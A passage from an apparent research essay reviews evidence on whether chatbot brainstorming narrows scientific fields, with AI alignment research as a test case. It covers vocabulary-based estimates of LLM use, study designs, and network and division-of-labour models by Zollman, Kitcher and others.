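The four recent studies seem to disagree, but they compare different people and measure different things.

| Study | Whose work | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Natural scientists' papers, with and without AI methods | 1980–2025 | Range of topics in samples of equal size |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Bing and Google users; authors of preprints | 2018 to mid-2024 | Age, type and fame of what people read and cite |
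| Zheng and colleagues | Established scientists, mostly in biomedicine | 2011–2025 | Fields per person; how evenly papers cover topics |
| Bekkerman and colleagues | All available papers in five disciplines | 2015–2025 | Differences in terminology between random papers |

The same decision can count as broadening in one study and narrowing in another. When a biologist with a conventional laboratory adds a machine learning project on a large public dataset, she publishes in a new field, which raises the average that Zheng and colleagues report. But her paper also joins the crowded group of AI papers that Hao and colleagues describe. Whether biology as a whole narrows depends on what she gives up to make time for the project.

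The results for biomedicine are harder to reconcile. Zheng and colleagues found papers spreading more evenly over topics, while Bekkerman and colleagues found little change, or a slight decline, in how much papers differ. Sampling could explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues included only scientists with at least three publications from before 2022, which excludes newcomers, who might be more inclined to follow a chatbot's suggestions. Both studies could also be right if scientists are applying the same techniques to a wider range of topics.

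No study here separates scientists who asked a model for a research direction from those who asked it to correct their English. The second group is much larger, so averages over all AI users could easily miss a strong effect on the few who let a model choose their topic. But by the earlier formula, a strong effect on a small group would do little to narrow a whole field. The records are therefore evidence against chatbots having greatly narrowed entire disciplines by 2025, but they do not rule out narrowing in particular fields.

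The publication records may also be too early to show an effect. A project begun after a conversation with ChatGPT in 2023 might not appear in a journal until 2025 or later, particularly in medicine, where recruiting patients takes time. Most papers from 2023, and many from 2024, must have come from ideas that predate the chatbots. When Bekkerman and colleagues moved the assumed turning point from 2022 to 2023, the decline in the health sciences became statistically significant, which they attributed to slow biomedical publishing. Such a delay would also fit with chatbots having begun to influence which projects people start, but with only two years of data after the turning point, missed boilerplate is at least as likely an explanation.

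## How convergence caused by models could be detected in one field

AI alignment would be a good field for testing whether brainstorming with models causes narrowing, because its researchers publish quickly, often as preprints and forum posts. An idea from a chatbot could appear in public within months.

The main difficulty is that fields also narrow for other reasons, such as a funder's new priority, a fashion or a breakthrough. One example may be emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more generally. The finding quickly led to further work, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, an annual list of research in the field, includes 17 outputs on it. People may have joined in simply because the result was surprising, without any chatbot suggesting it.

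Growth in the number of papers can also look like convergence. The review's *Methodology* page estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year. The number of pairs of papers then grows by about 44% a year (1.2² = 1.44), and so does the number of very similar pairs, even if researchers choose their directions as before. A study should therefore compare samples of equal size, or the share of pairs that are very similar.

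### Collecting and classifying the work

The first step is to collect papers and forum posts in the same way for every year. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) combined 707 arXiv papers with 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss unfinished ideas. The apparent fall in the number of arXiv papers after 2019 was due only to how the team had collected them.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a newer database of close to 4,000 papers. The search began with about 350 papers, found largely by asking Claude. It then gathered some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read the relevant ones. This is a quick way to build a reading list, but it could make the field look narrower than it is, because work on a neglected direction may not cite three of the starting papers, and Claude may have picked famous ones.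 It would be safer to take every post on a forum and every preprint that matches fixed search terms.

The next step is to sort the work into research directions. The annual reviews can't be compared directly, because their categories change from year to year and the 2025 team searched more thoroughly than before. A study needs one scheme for all years, chosen before anyone knows which papers show signs of model use. A scheme based only on papers written before ChatGPT would put emergent misalignment and every other new direction under "other". Basing it on a random sample of papers from all years, with the dates removed, would avoid this. People should probably do much of the sorting, since the review's team tried automated clustering and found it worked poorly.

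### Estimating model use from vocabulary

Authors often don't disclose that they used a model, so researchers estimate model use from word frequencies. The method is based on excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) used word frequencies in biomedical abstracts from 2021 and 2022 to predict those for 2024. The word "potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than predicted, which suggests that at least 4.5% of the abstracts were written or edited with a model. The same calculation for abstracts containing any of 222 rarer words raised this minimum to about 11%.

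The true share can be much higher, because many abstracts that went through a model contain none of these words, and some would have contained them anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allow for this. Let *q* be the share of texts that contain a word, *p* the share expected without models, and *r* the share among texts written with a model's help. If β is the share of texts written with such help, then

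q = (1 − β)p + βr, so β = (q − p) / (r − p).

Nobody can observe *r*, but it cannot be more than 1, which gives

β ≥ (q − p) / (1 − p).

In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. Subtraction gives a minimum of 17% for the share of abstracts written with a model's help, while the formula gives 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. If the set of words is well chosen, nearly every text written with a model's help contains at least one of them, so *r* is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers showed signs of a model's help.

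The estimate depends on a projection that becomes less reliable every year, as people pick up words from chatbots or deliberately avoid them. Word lists also go out of date. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and then dropped sharply. A useful check is to apply the method to years before chatbots existed, when it should find almost nothing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) includes this check.

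Elazar and Antoniak (2026) used such a check in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written* to correct a different estimator, which wrongly attributed 13.1% of computer science review papers from 2020–2022 to models, but only 1.9% of other papers. If an estimator flags 30% of recent papers and 13% of old ones, and never misses a model's text, the corrected share is (0.30 − 0.13)/(1 − 0.13), or about 20%. In alignment, the correction should be made separately for each type of writing, because philosophical forum posts and machine learning papers may have very different false positive rates.

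### Why prose says little about where an idea came from

Even a perfect estimate of who writes with a model would be a poor guide to who brainstorms with one. Kobak and colleagues found that nearly all the excess words of the pandemic concerned content, such as "remdesivir", while nearly all those of 2024 concerned style, such as "intricate". The style words show that a model probably affected a paper's wording, but they have little to do with its topic. A researcher could also take an idea from a chatbot and write the whole paper without help.

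Most recorded uses of models concern wording. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 80% of acknowledgements of ChatGPT in papers were for editing and proofreading. In passages of equal length, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of a model in 68% of Discussion sections but only 32% of Methods sections. The estimates also range from 28% of papers in the UK to 85% in South Korea in 2025, so comparing papers with and without these signs partly means comparing countries.

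Comparing authors whose prose shows signs of a model with other authors can greatly understate the effect of taking topics from models. Suppose 20% of the first group took their topic from a model, as did 10% of the second. If taking a topic from a model changes an average score by 1 point, the two groups will differ by only 0.1 points. Asking researchers at the start of each project where the idea came from would give much better data, though they may not remember or want to say.

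### Comparing adopters with similar researchers

One possible design follows researchers before and after they start using models, and subtracts the change among similar researchers who don't. Kusumegi and colleagues applied this design to references. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) uses a version that numbers each author's papers backwards and forwards from the first one with signs of a model's help, and gives non-adopters an artificial adoption date for comparison.

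A study would have to pool each group's papers to measure convergence. Suppose the effective number of directions falls from 20 to 15 among adopters and from 20 to 17 among an equally large group of non-adopters. The estimated effect is then (15 − 20) − (17 − 20) = −2, a loss of two directions.

The weak point is that people choose whether and when to adopt a model. A researcher who moves into a fashionable topic may start using a model at the same time, perhaps to publish faster, and the move would then look like an effect of the model. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core areas of AI from their sample so that the rapid growth of AI research would not distort their results on productivity, but a study of alignment can't do that. Non-adopters are also becoming rare. Those who remain read the adopters' papers, so if a model leads a few prominent people to a topic and everyone else follows,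 both groups converge and comparing them won't reveal the model's influence. The design also leaves out newcomers to the field, because it needs authors who published before they adopted.

Comparing groups that rely on models to different degrees avoids having to label each author as a model user or non-user. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) compared articles from institutions where English is the dominant language with articles from institutions where it isn't. After 2022, the novelty of abstracts in the second group fell by about 0.18 standard deviations relative to the first. Either more similar ideas or more similar wording could explain this. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication* (2026) found that both topics and style had shifted since ChatGPT's release, and used model-written text on controlled topics to tell the two apart. A study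 of alignment would also need to separate changes in ideas from changes in wording.

### Bans, outages and staggered access

Self-selection matters less when something outside researchers' control cuts off their access. Italy blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban late that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data on more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers' daily activity in Italy with that in Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of the ban, less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce something. The effect then shrank, and Italians appeared to be getting around the ban with virtual private networks.

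A few days without ChatGPT can change how much code someone writes but are unlikely to change a research agenda, and outages are usually even shorter. Some countries have had no official access for years, but people there use ChatGPT anyway. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) found more signs of ChatGPT use in preprints from countries where OpenAI does not offer it, such as China and Russia, than in preprints from countries with access, probably because of workarounds and a high demand for help with English.

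Universities that bought access at different times could provide a longer comparison, but the first to buy probably differ from the rest, and researchers could already use free chatbots before their university bought access. A fellowship programme for new alignment researchers could provide better evidence by running a randomised experiment. Since nearly everyone now has a chatbot, it would have to vary how fellows use them, for example by asking a randomly chosen half to settle on a project before consulting one. However, a programme with a few dozen fellows could detect only a large effect.

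### Whether papers move towards models' proposals

A resemblance test would check whether papers written after a model's release moved towards the model's proposals more than towards human ones. It needs no information about who used the model. Researchers would take a model whose training data ended on a known date and ask it many times for research directions in the field, without web access. They would also collect an equal number of human agendas from the same period that the model had never seen, such as unpublished grant applications, and compare the later papers with both sets.

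For each paper, let M be its similarity to the closest model proposal and H its similarity to the closest human agenda. The estimated shift is

(average M after − average M before) − (average H after − average H before).

If M rises from 0.60 to 0.66 and H from 0.62 to 0.65, M has risen by 0.03 more than H, and this difference measures the papers' additional movement towards the model's proposals. The proposals, agendas and papers should all be in the same format. Otherwise, M might rise only because the papers' style had become more like the model's.

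The most serious objection is that a model may correctly predict where a field is going. Its training data includes researchers' stated plans, and many people may think of a sensible suggestion without its help. Papers would then move towards the model's proposals even if nobody had seen them. The models that Tang and Yang tested were not especially good at predicting the next year's keywords, but even moderate accuracy could produce a shift of 0.03. The problem would be worse if the training data included later papers without the investigators' knowledge.

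Timing provides a partial check. Models are usually released some months after their training data ends, and nobody outside the company can follow their advice before then. If papers already move towards a model's proposals during those months, the model is probably predicting the field. A second check is to train a model only on text from before, say, 2016 and compare its proposals with the papers of the next few years. Nobody could have consulted it at the time, so any match measures prediction alone. The most convincing evidence of influence would be a shift towards odd proposals that only one popular model makes, but there may be few of these because different models so often make the same proposals.

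### Why an average can hide the effect

Even with a good design, the result depends on what the study measures. Tang and Yang's models produced ideas with a mean pairwise distance of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers. Suppose that a share *s* of a field's papers start from a model's idea, and that a mixed pair (one paper from each source) is as far apart as two human papers. Only pairs in which both papers come from a model are closer together, and they make up *s*² of all pairs. The field's mean distance is therefore

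0.599 − 0.045*s*².

| Share of papers that start from a model | Mean distance in the field | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 0 |
| One third | 0.594 | 0.005 |
| Half | 0.588 | 0.011 |
| All | 0.554 | 0.045 |

If a third of the papers start from a model, the mean distance falls by less than 1%. Ordinary fashion could easily cause a fall that small. In the earlier example with ten directions, the mean falls by about 0.005 when the most popular direction grows from 10 researchers to 19 or 20. The mean might also not fall at all, because if mixed pairs were 0.610 apart instead of 0.599, it would stay at 0.599 even though a third of the papers came from a narrower source.

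Counting near-duplicates is a more sensitive test because they are rare to begin with. In the opening example, if a third of the hundred researchers follow the models, the number of matching pairs rises from about 99 to 130, an increase of 31%. A study could count near-duplicates by teams that started at about the same time, have no co-authors in common and don't cite each other. Such duplicates also happened before chatbots, so the count needs a baseline from earlier years. If models are responsible, the additional duplicates should mostly be on directions that models often propose.

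Abandoned directions are just as easy to miss in an average, since a direction with 1% of a field's papers can disappear with almost no effect on the mean distance. The annual review's "Graveyard" of inactive agendas could be a starting point for finding them. But directions also end because they fail, or because their few researchers leave. A fairer test would compare directions that were equally small and old in 2022, to see whether those that models rarely propose were more likely to die out. Models may rarely propose a direction because its prospects already looked poor, so the test should also match directions by how well they were doing at the time, such as whether new people were still joining.

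## Models of scientific communities that settle too early

If chatbots do make a field converge, the field might still be better off, because researchers have to settle on a method eventually and further work on inferior methods is mostly wasted. The danger is premature convergence, in which researchers agree on one approach before the evidence could have shown that another is better. Much of the theory about premature convergence comes from simulations in which artificial scientists test methods and share their results.

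### How bad luck can eliminate the better method

The best-known of these simulations comes from the philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In it, medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they all know, and a new one, which is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher starts with an estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better. They then repeat three steps.

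1. Each researcher uses the treatment that seems better, which is the new one if their probability is above 0.5.
2. Each sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a communication network.
3. Each updates their probability by Bayes' rule.

If the probability is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × P(result if the new treatment is better) / P(result if it is worse).

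Results from the old treatment don't change these probabilities, because everyone already knows how well it works. Once every researcher's probability is below 0.5, nobody uses the new treatment, so no more evidence about it arrives and the group never returns to it.

In Zollman's example, four researchers, A to D, start with probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one, so only C and D try it. The new treatment is better, but both get a disappointing result. The probability of such a result is 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each result multiplies the odds by two thirds. If everyone sees both results, D's odds fall from 1.94 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. The others end up at 0.18, 0.30 and 0.32. All four now prefer the old treatment, so they never try the better one again. When the new treatment is better, this happens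 16% of the time (0.4²), even though nobody reasons badly.

To see how less communication can help, suppose that A and B each exchange results with C and D, but A and B don't talk to each other, and neither do C and D. A good result has a probability of 0.6 if the new treatment is better and 0.4 if it is worse, so it multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 1.5. The table shows how probable each researcher thinks it is that the new treatment is better, if every result after the first round is good.

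| Round | Results from the new treatment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 1 | C bad, D bad | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| 2 | D good | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 3 | D good | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 4 | D good | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 5 | B good, D good | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.91 |

D never hears about C's bad result, so D keeps testing the new treatment and eventually persuades the others to return to it. This still takes some luck, because if D's result in round 2 had also been bad, D's probability would have dropped to 0.46 and all four would have given up. They would also have given up after round 1 if C and D had been neighbours.

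### Slower but more often right

Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each of several networks, and the new treatment was always the better one. Groups found it most often when they formed a ring, in which each researcher has only two neighbours, and least often in a complete network, where everyone sees everyone's results. But the complete networks that did find it were much faster, because favourable results also spread slowly around a ring.

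The same trade-off appeared when Zollman tried every possible network of up to six researchers. In four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any link would have split the group in two. The fastest networks were complete or nearly complete. When the new treatment performed worse than expected, about four times as many researchers changed their minds in a complete network as in the most reliable one.

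The benefit comes from transient diversity, in which researchers spread their effort over rival approaches for long enough to test them and then reach agreement. Stubbornness can also produce it. Suppose two researchers both estimate that a new method works 55% of the time, but the first is as confident as if the estimate came from 20 trials and the second as if it came from 2,000. They then see 3 successes in 10 new trials. The first researcher's estimate falls to 47%, while the second's stays at about 55%. If the old method works 50% of the time, only the second researcher keeps testing the new one.

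*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) reviews this research and lists strong initial opinions, sparse networks and even confirmation bias as ways to keep a group exploring. But these mechanisms delay agreement, and some can split a community permanently. In simulations in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018), scientists who distrusted evidence from people with different beliefs formed lasting factions, and their beliefs were generally less accurate.

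Peptic ulcers are the usual historical example of premature convergence. In 1954, a large study found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and for decades most doctors blamed ulcers on excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for discovering that a bacterium was the main cause. However, researchers seem to have largely abandoned the bacterial theory before 1954, so this may not be a case of one result misleading everyone.

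### When communication does no harm

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. In the original simulations, the old method worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. A researcher who ran 1,000 trials of the new method would get 501 successes on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. About 46% of such batches would have fewer than 500 successes, making the new method look worse than the old one. If the new method worked 52.5% of the time, only about 5% of batches would.

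In groups of ten, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new method worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. It also shrank in larger groups. With a hundred researchers and the original success rates, complete networks found the better method 99.12% of the time and rings 100%, but complete networks took 20 rounds on average, compared with 1,977 for rings. The ring's advantage was larger when researchers collected less data in each round.

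Restricting communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, the group is small and data are scarce. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that nobody knows which real communities fit this description, and conclude that people had placed too much confidence in the effect. Still, the effect is probably not specific to one simulation. In several experiments cited in Zollman's review, groups of people searching for good solutions to a problem sometimes did better when they could see less of one another's work.

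More communication can also be better. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a variant in which scientists sometimes try the method they believe is worse. If they do this often enough, complete networks outperform rings, because evidence about both methods keeps arriving and everyone can use all of it.

Borg, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, also found that communication tends to help. Their simulated scientists explore the arguments for a theory and look for replies when they discover an objection. When each group's members all began on the same theory, groups that always shared their findings with other groups finished faster than those that shared less often, and were about as successful. Groups that shared nothing did worst. But Borg and colleagues counted a simulation as successful if no theory had more followers than the best one,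 which is easier to achieve than agreement by everyone on the best theory.

Withholding data is an odd remedy for a field that has too little of it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that scientists could instead keep testing methods that look unpromising, or require more evidence before dropping one. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo compare five influences on premature convergence in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (2025): network density, community size, the strength of initial beliefs, adaptive learning methods, and weak ties (looser connections, often between otherwise separate groups). They find that reducing communication is only one way to improve accuracy, and that improvements often take a lot of resources. In the example with a hundred researchers, the ring gained less than one percentage point of accuracy but took about a hundred times as many rounds of work.

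### Conformity

Zollman's researchers care only about which method works. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, studied researchers who also want to do what their colleagues do. If *a* of a researcher's neighbours use method A and *b* of them use method B, the value of A to that researcher is

estimated success rate of A + k(a − b),

where k is the strength of the desire to conform. The value of B is the same with A and B swapped. Suppose a researcher correctly believes that A works 50% of the time and B 55%, but six colleagues use A and only three use B. If k is 0.1, A is worth 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80 and B only 0.55 − 0.30 = 0.25, so the researcher uses A despite knowing that B is better. If k is 0.0005, the values are about 0.50 and 0.55, and the researcher uses B.

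In groups of ten, raising k from 0.0005 to 0.1 reduced the share of simulations in which everyone used the better method from 96% to 55%. The effect was worse with more methods. With five methods and a k of 0.5, groups settled on the best one 19% of the time, about as often as random choice would, compared with more than 88% for groups with no desire to conform.

Conformity can be useful. Weatherall and O'Connor discuss an earlier model in which each person starts with independent information that is probably right. Adopting the majority view then often helps, because that view combines what many people know. The model fits a promising new method less well, because most people may start out sceptical of it.

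### Agents that can consider several theories

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) distinguishes between scientists telling each other what a theory predicts and telling each other how strongly they support it. Its pluralist agents consider several theories, with separate beliefs about what each theory predicts and how much support it has. A monist agent has only one set of estimates to adjust.

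The simulations used two 18th-century theories of combustion. According to the phlogiston theory, burning releases a substance, so a solid should get lighter. According to the oxygen theory, the solid takes up oxygen and should get heavier. In one simulation, 24 pluralist agents first saw evidence for phlogiston, and then the evidence changed to favour oxygen. Only four agents saw the change clearly, while the other twenty got very weak evidence of it. When the agents shared how strongly they supported each theory, the twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When they shared only their beliefs about each theory's predictions, the twenty changed their minds more slowly than with no communication, although their predictions improved slightly.

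Hallgren and colleagues conclude that network models need pluralist agents. This is reasonable if the aim is to represent a change of theory, because a monist agent has no theories to choose between. But as they acknowledge, their simulations do not show that pluralism helps scientists discover more. Both theories stay available throughout, and the agents receive evidence about them whatever they believe. So, unlike the researchers in Zollman's model, the agents cannot lose a good theory by failing to test it.

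Sharing support worked well in this case because the four informed agents were right, but it can also hide evidence. In the "information cascades" that Zollman's review describes, people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people announce red. The fourth draws two blue marbles and one red, but reasonably says red too, because the earlier announcements outweigh one small sample. Later people never learn about the blue marbles, and the group can settle on the wrong colour even if most of the marbles they drew were the right colour.

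Hallgren and colleagues suggest that a language model might behave like a monist agent if it combines everything it learns into one account. Alternatively, it might summarize what theories predict without tracking which ones the evidence supports. They tested no language models and leave the question open.

### What a shared language model corresponds to

None of these simulations includes a chatbot that everyone consults. Such a chatbot could be modeled as a link between all researchers, a shared starting belief or a shared set of options, and each would affect a field differently.

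A chatbot that finds and summarizes the latest papers for everyone links researchers to one another's results. This could make a field more like Zollman's complete network, in which one misleading result can turn everyone away from a good method. The limits that Rosenstock and colleagues found would apply here too, so the harm should be small unless the problem is hard and the community is small. Researchers also already read many of the same papers, and a model that answers without searching cannot pass on results published after its training.

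Researchers who ask the same chatbot which approach is most promising, and believe its answer, start with the same belief. Suppose a new method is better than the old one, and ten researchers start with independent estimates of the probability that it is, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, as in Zollman's simulations. The chance that all ten estimates are below 0.5, so that nobody tries the new method, is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten instead adopt the opinion of a chatbot that favours the better method 90% of the time, there is a 10% chance that nobody ever tests that method. But when the chatbot is right, all ten test the better method from the start and quickly collect a lot of data on it. A common belief could therefore help or harm the group, depending on how reliable the chatbot is and how often the ten would have gone wrong without it.

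This also limits the case for stubbornness, because strong initial beliefs preserve diversity only if people hold different ones. If everyone is equally confident in the old method, nobody collects the evidence that could change their minds.

Brainstorming mainly affects which options researchers consider. A researcher who asks for a project idea gets a list of directions, usually with little new evidence for or against them. Zollman's basic model doesn't include this effect, because everyone in it knows about both treatments from the start. His result is about how people share evidence on methods they already know, so it isn't direct evidence that considering fewer options does harm.

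A narrower range of suggestions can still cause a field to miss good directions. In the opening example, each of the models' forty less common directions has a 1% chance of coming up when a researcher asks. The chance that none of the hundred researchers gets a particular one of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On average, about 15 of the forty would go untried, as would the five that the models never propose. The field would miss these 20 or so directions without having seen bad results from any of them. If researchers had picked evenly from all fifty directions available without a model, they would have missed only about 7.

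*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* makes a similar distinction between widening the range of solutions a group searches and slowing the spread of solutions within it. Zollman's sparse networks slow the spread. They would not help researchers find a direction that none of them is considering, and could make matters worse, because if one researcher did discover it, the others would take longer to hear about it. A field that is considering a narrow range of directions may therefore need more communication.

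Landscape models match brainstorming more closely. As *Better than Best* explains, they represent possible solutions as many points of different heights, and researchers search for a high one. If everyone starts in the same few places, they may all climb the same hill and miss a higher one elsewhere. According to Zollman's review, spreading out helps mainly when the landscape is rugged, with many separate peaks. On a smooth landscape, researchers can reach the top from almost anywhere, so a shared starting point does little harm.

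A single answer from a chatbot can have several of these effects. If a researcher asks for twenty directions and the chatbot ranks them, the long list gives researchers more options, but the ranking gives every user the same starting belief. The chatbot may also encourage conformity if it recommends whatever is already popular. Even without a popularity bias, it could have a similar effect by always putting the same direction first.

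Researchers who choose their projects without the chatbot would avoid both the common menu and the common belief. Willis (2026), in *A Social Defense of Strategic Epistemic Isolation*, argues that the wider community can benefit, under certain conditions, when some people deliberately isolate themselves. These researchers can still follow their colleagues' results, so the objection to withholding data does not apply to them.

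## Dividing researchers among directions, and the cost of choosing alike

In Zollman's simulations, a group goes wrong because early results mislead it. A group can also do badly when everyone is right about which direction is most promising, because they may all choose it and leave the others untried.

### Why some people should pursue the less promising direction

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-rays, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. But only model building would have worked, so they have not found the structure.

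To see how much a group can gain by splitting up, suppose that direction A is workable with probability 0.6 and direction B with probability 0.3, independently of each other. If a direction is workable, n researchers succeed with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so each additional person helps less than the one before. With n people on A and m on B, the chance that at least one direction succeeds is

1 − [1 − 0.6(1 − 0.8ⁿ)] × [1 − 0.3(1 − 0.8ᵐ)].

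| Researchers | Everyone on A | Best split | Chance of success with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.536 | 8 on A, 2 on B | 0.553 |
| 30 | 0.599 | 18 on A, 12 on B | 0.704 |

Splitting up raises the chance of success by less than two percentage points for ten researchers and by more than ten points for thirty. In the larger group, moving twelve people from A to B barely lowers the chance of success on A, because the remaining eighteen are nearly certain to succeed if A is workable. A group of six or fewer does best when everyone works on A.

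The example also shows how much better a chatbot's ideas would have to be to make up for crowding. Suppose its advice sent everyone to an improved version of A. To match the best split, A's chance of being workable would have to rise from 0.60 to 0.62 with ten researchers, and to about 0.70 with thirty.

Kitcher derives a general condition for splitting up. If the two methods have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being workable, and N people are available, a split is best when

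ln(p₁/p₂) < kN,

where k measures how quickly each method responds to additional people. A split therefore makes sense if the group is large, if a few people can make good progress, or if the methods are about equally promising. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work. In the example both might, which makes splitting slightly less attractive than his condition implies.

### How credit can spread researchers out

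A researcher who thinks only about their own chance of solving the problem would still choose A, since one person working alone has a 12% chance there and a 6% chance on B. Kitcher suggests that ambition can help spread researchers across directions. Suppose there is a prize for each direction that succeeds, and everyone working on that direction is equally likely to win it. If all ten researchers are on A, each has a 5.4% chance of a prize, so one of them could improve their chance to 6% by moving to B. A second person would not follow, because they would have a 5.4% chance sharing B, compared with 5.8% if they stayed on A.

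The group ends up with nine people on A and one on B, and a success rate of 0.548. Thirty selfish researchers would settle at 21 on A and 9 on B, with a success rate of 0.700. In both cases, they do nearly as well as a planner could, and better than if they all picked the most promising direction.

In practice, credit for a discovery goes mostly to whoever makes it first. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explains this custom as a way of allocating effort among research programmes. He argues that it works especially well when a second success adds little to the first. But it can fail, as Strevens discusses in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). One possible reason is that scientists are reluctant to take risks. Weisberg (2013), in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*, found that rewarding risky research had a small but significant effect on a simulated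 community's progress.

Credit also spreads people out only if they know how crowded each direction is. If thirty researchers each get A from a chatbot and believe that nobody else has thought of it, they will all choose it. They also can't move to B if none of them has heard of it. Shared brainstorming could therefore weaken the incentive that Kitcher and Strevens describe, even if researchers want credit just as much as before.

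### When concentration wins

Some directions need a minimum number of people, perhaps because they require several kinds of expertise. Suppose fewer than five people can achieve nothing on either direction, and the other numbers stay the same. The only useful split of ten researchers is then five and five, which gives a success rate of 0.524, compared with 0.536 if everyone works on A. If the minimum were four, a split of six and four would still be slightly better than putting everyone on A, at 0.541.

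Even if a direction needs at least five researchers to have any chance of success, thirty researchers can still use the best split, but they may have trouble reaching it. If everyone starts on A, a person who moves to B alone has no chance of a prize, so nobody moves. If five people move together, each one's chance rises from 2% to 4%. Kitcher points out that laboratory directors can solve this problem by taking their whole staff with them. A chatbot could in principle also solve it by sending a few people to the same neglected direction, so some clustering of its suggestions might be useful.

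Concentration can also win when one option is clearly better. Kitcher considers two rival theories, one of which is true, with probabilities q₁ and q₂. If everyone works on the leading theory, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If the community splits, it has a probability p of settling the dispute, which is worth a smaller amount u₂. Splitting is better when

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

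For example, let u₁ be 1 and u₂ be 0.6. If the theories have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the community should split as long as splitting has more than a 17% chance of settling the dispute. If the probabilities are 85% and 15%, it should put everyone on the leading theory even if a split would certainly settle the dispute.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, most geologists rejected the theory because moving the continents seemed to require impossibly large forces, but Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing it. Kitcher argues that this was better for geology than if everyone had abandoned the theory, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable given the evidence.

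### Explorers and followers

Kitcher's scientists choose between known options and know how promising each one is. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) removed these assumptions. Its simulated scientists move around a grid of 10,201 research approaches, most of them worthless, with two hills where the results are more significant. Each scientist sees only their immediate surroundings. Independent scientists ignore one another and try to climb. Followers prefer approaches that others have already tried successfully, and mavericks prefer ones that nobody has tried.

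Mavericks appeared to do far better than the others. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers also raised the share of significant approaches explored from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers, and that a few mavericks among many followers may be the best mix if being a maverick has serious drawbacks.

Much of this came from programming errors. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports that, in the original code, independent scientists on flat ground stood still 98% of the time. Isolated followers stepped back and forth between two squares, in effect following themselves. The table compares the original results for groups of ten with those from corrected programs. The times are averages for the groups that found both peaks.

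| Type of scientist | Original: found both peaks | Original: average steps | Corrected: found both peaks | Corrected: average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | none | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

Alexander and colleagues also counted each type's discoveries separately. A hundred followers explored 23% of the significant approaches without mavericks, and 21% when fifty mavericks joined them. So the mavericks contributed their own discoveries but did not help the followers.

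The corrected model still allows a division of labour, because people who choose in the same way can end up working on different things. Alexander and colleagues tested a "swarm" in which every scientist follows the same rule, which includes turning away from anyone who gets too close. With a hundred scientists, half of these swarms found both peaks within 37 steps, while the typical group of mavericks or followers needed more than 50. By analogy, a field could rely on a single chatbot and still spread out if the chatbot took account of what it had suggested to others, which current chatbots normally don't do.

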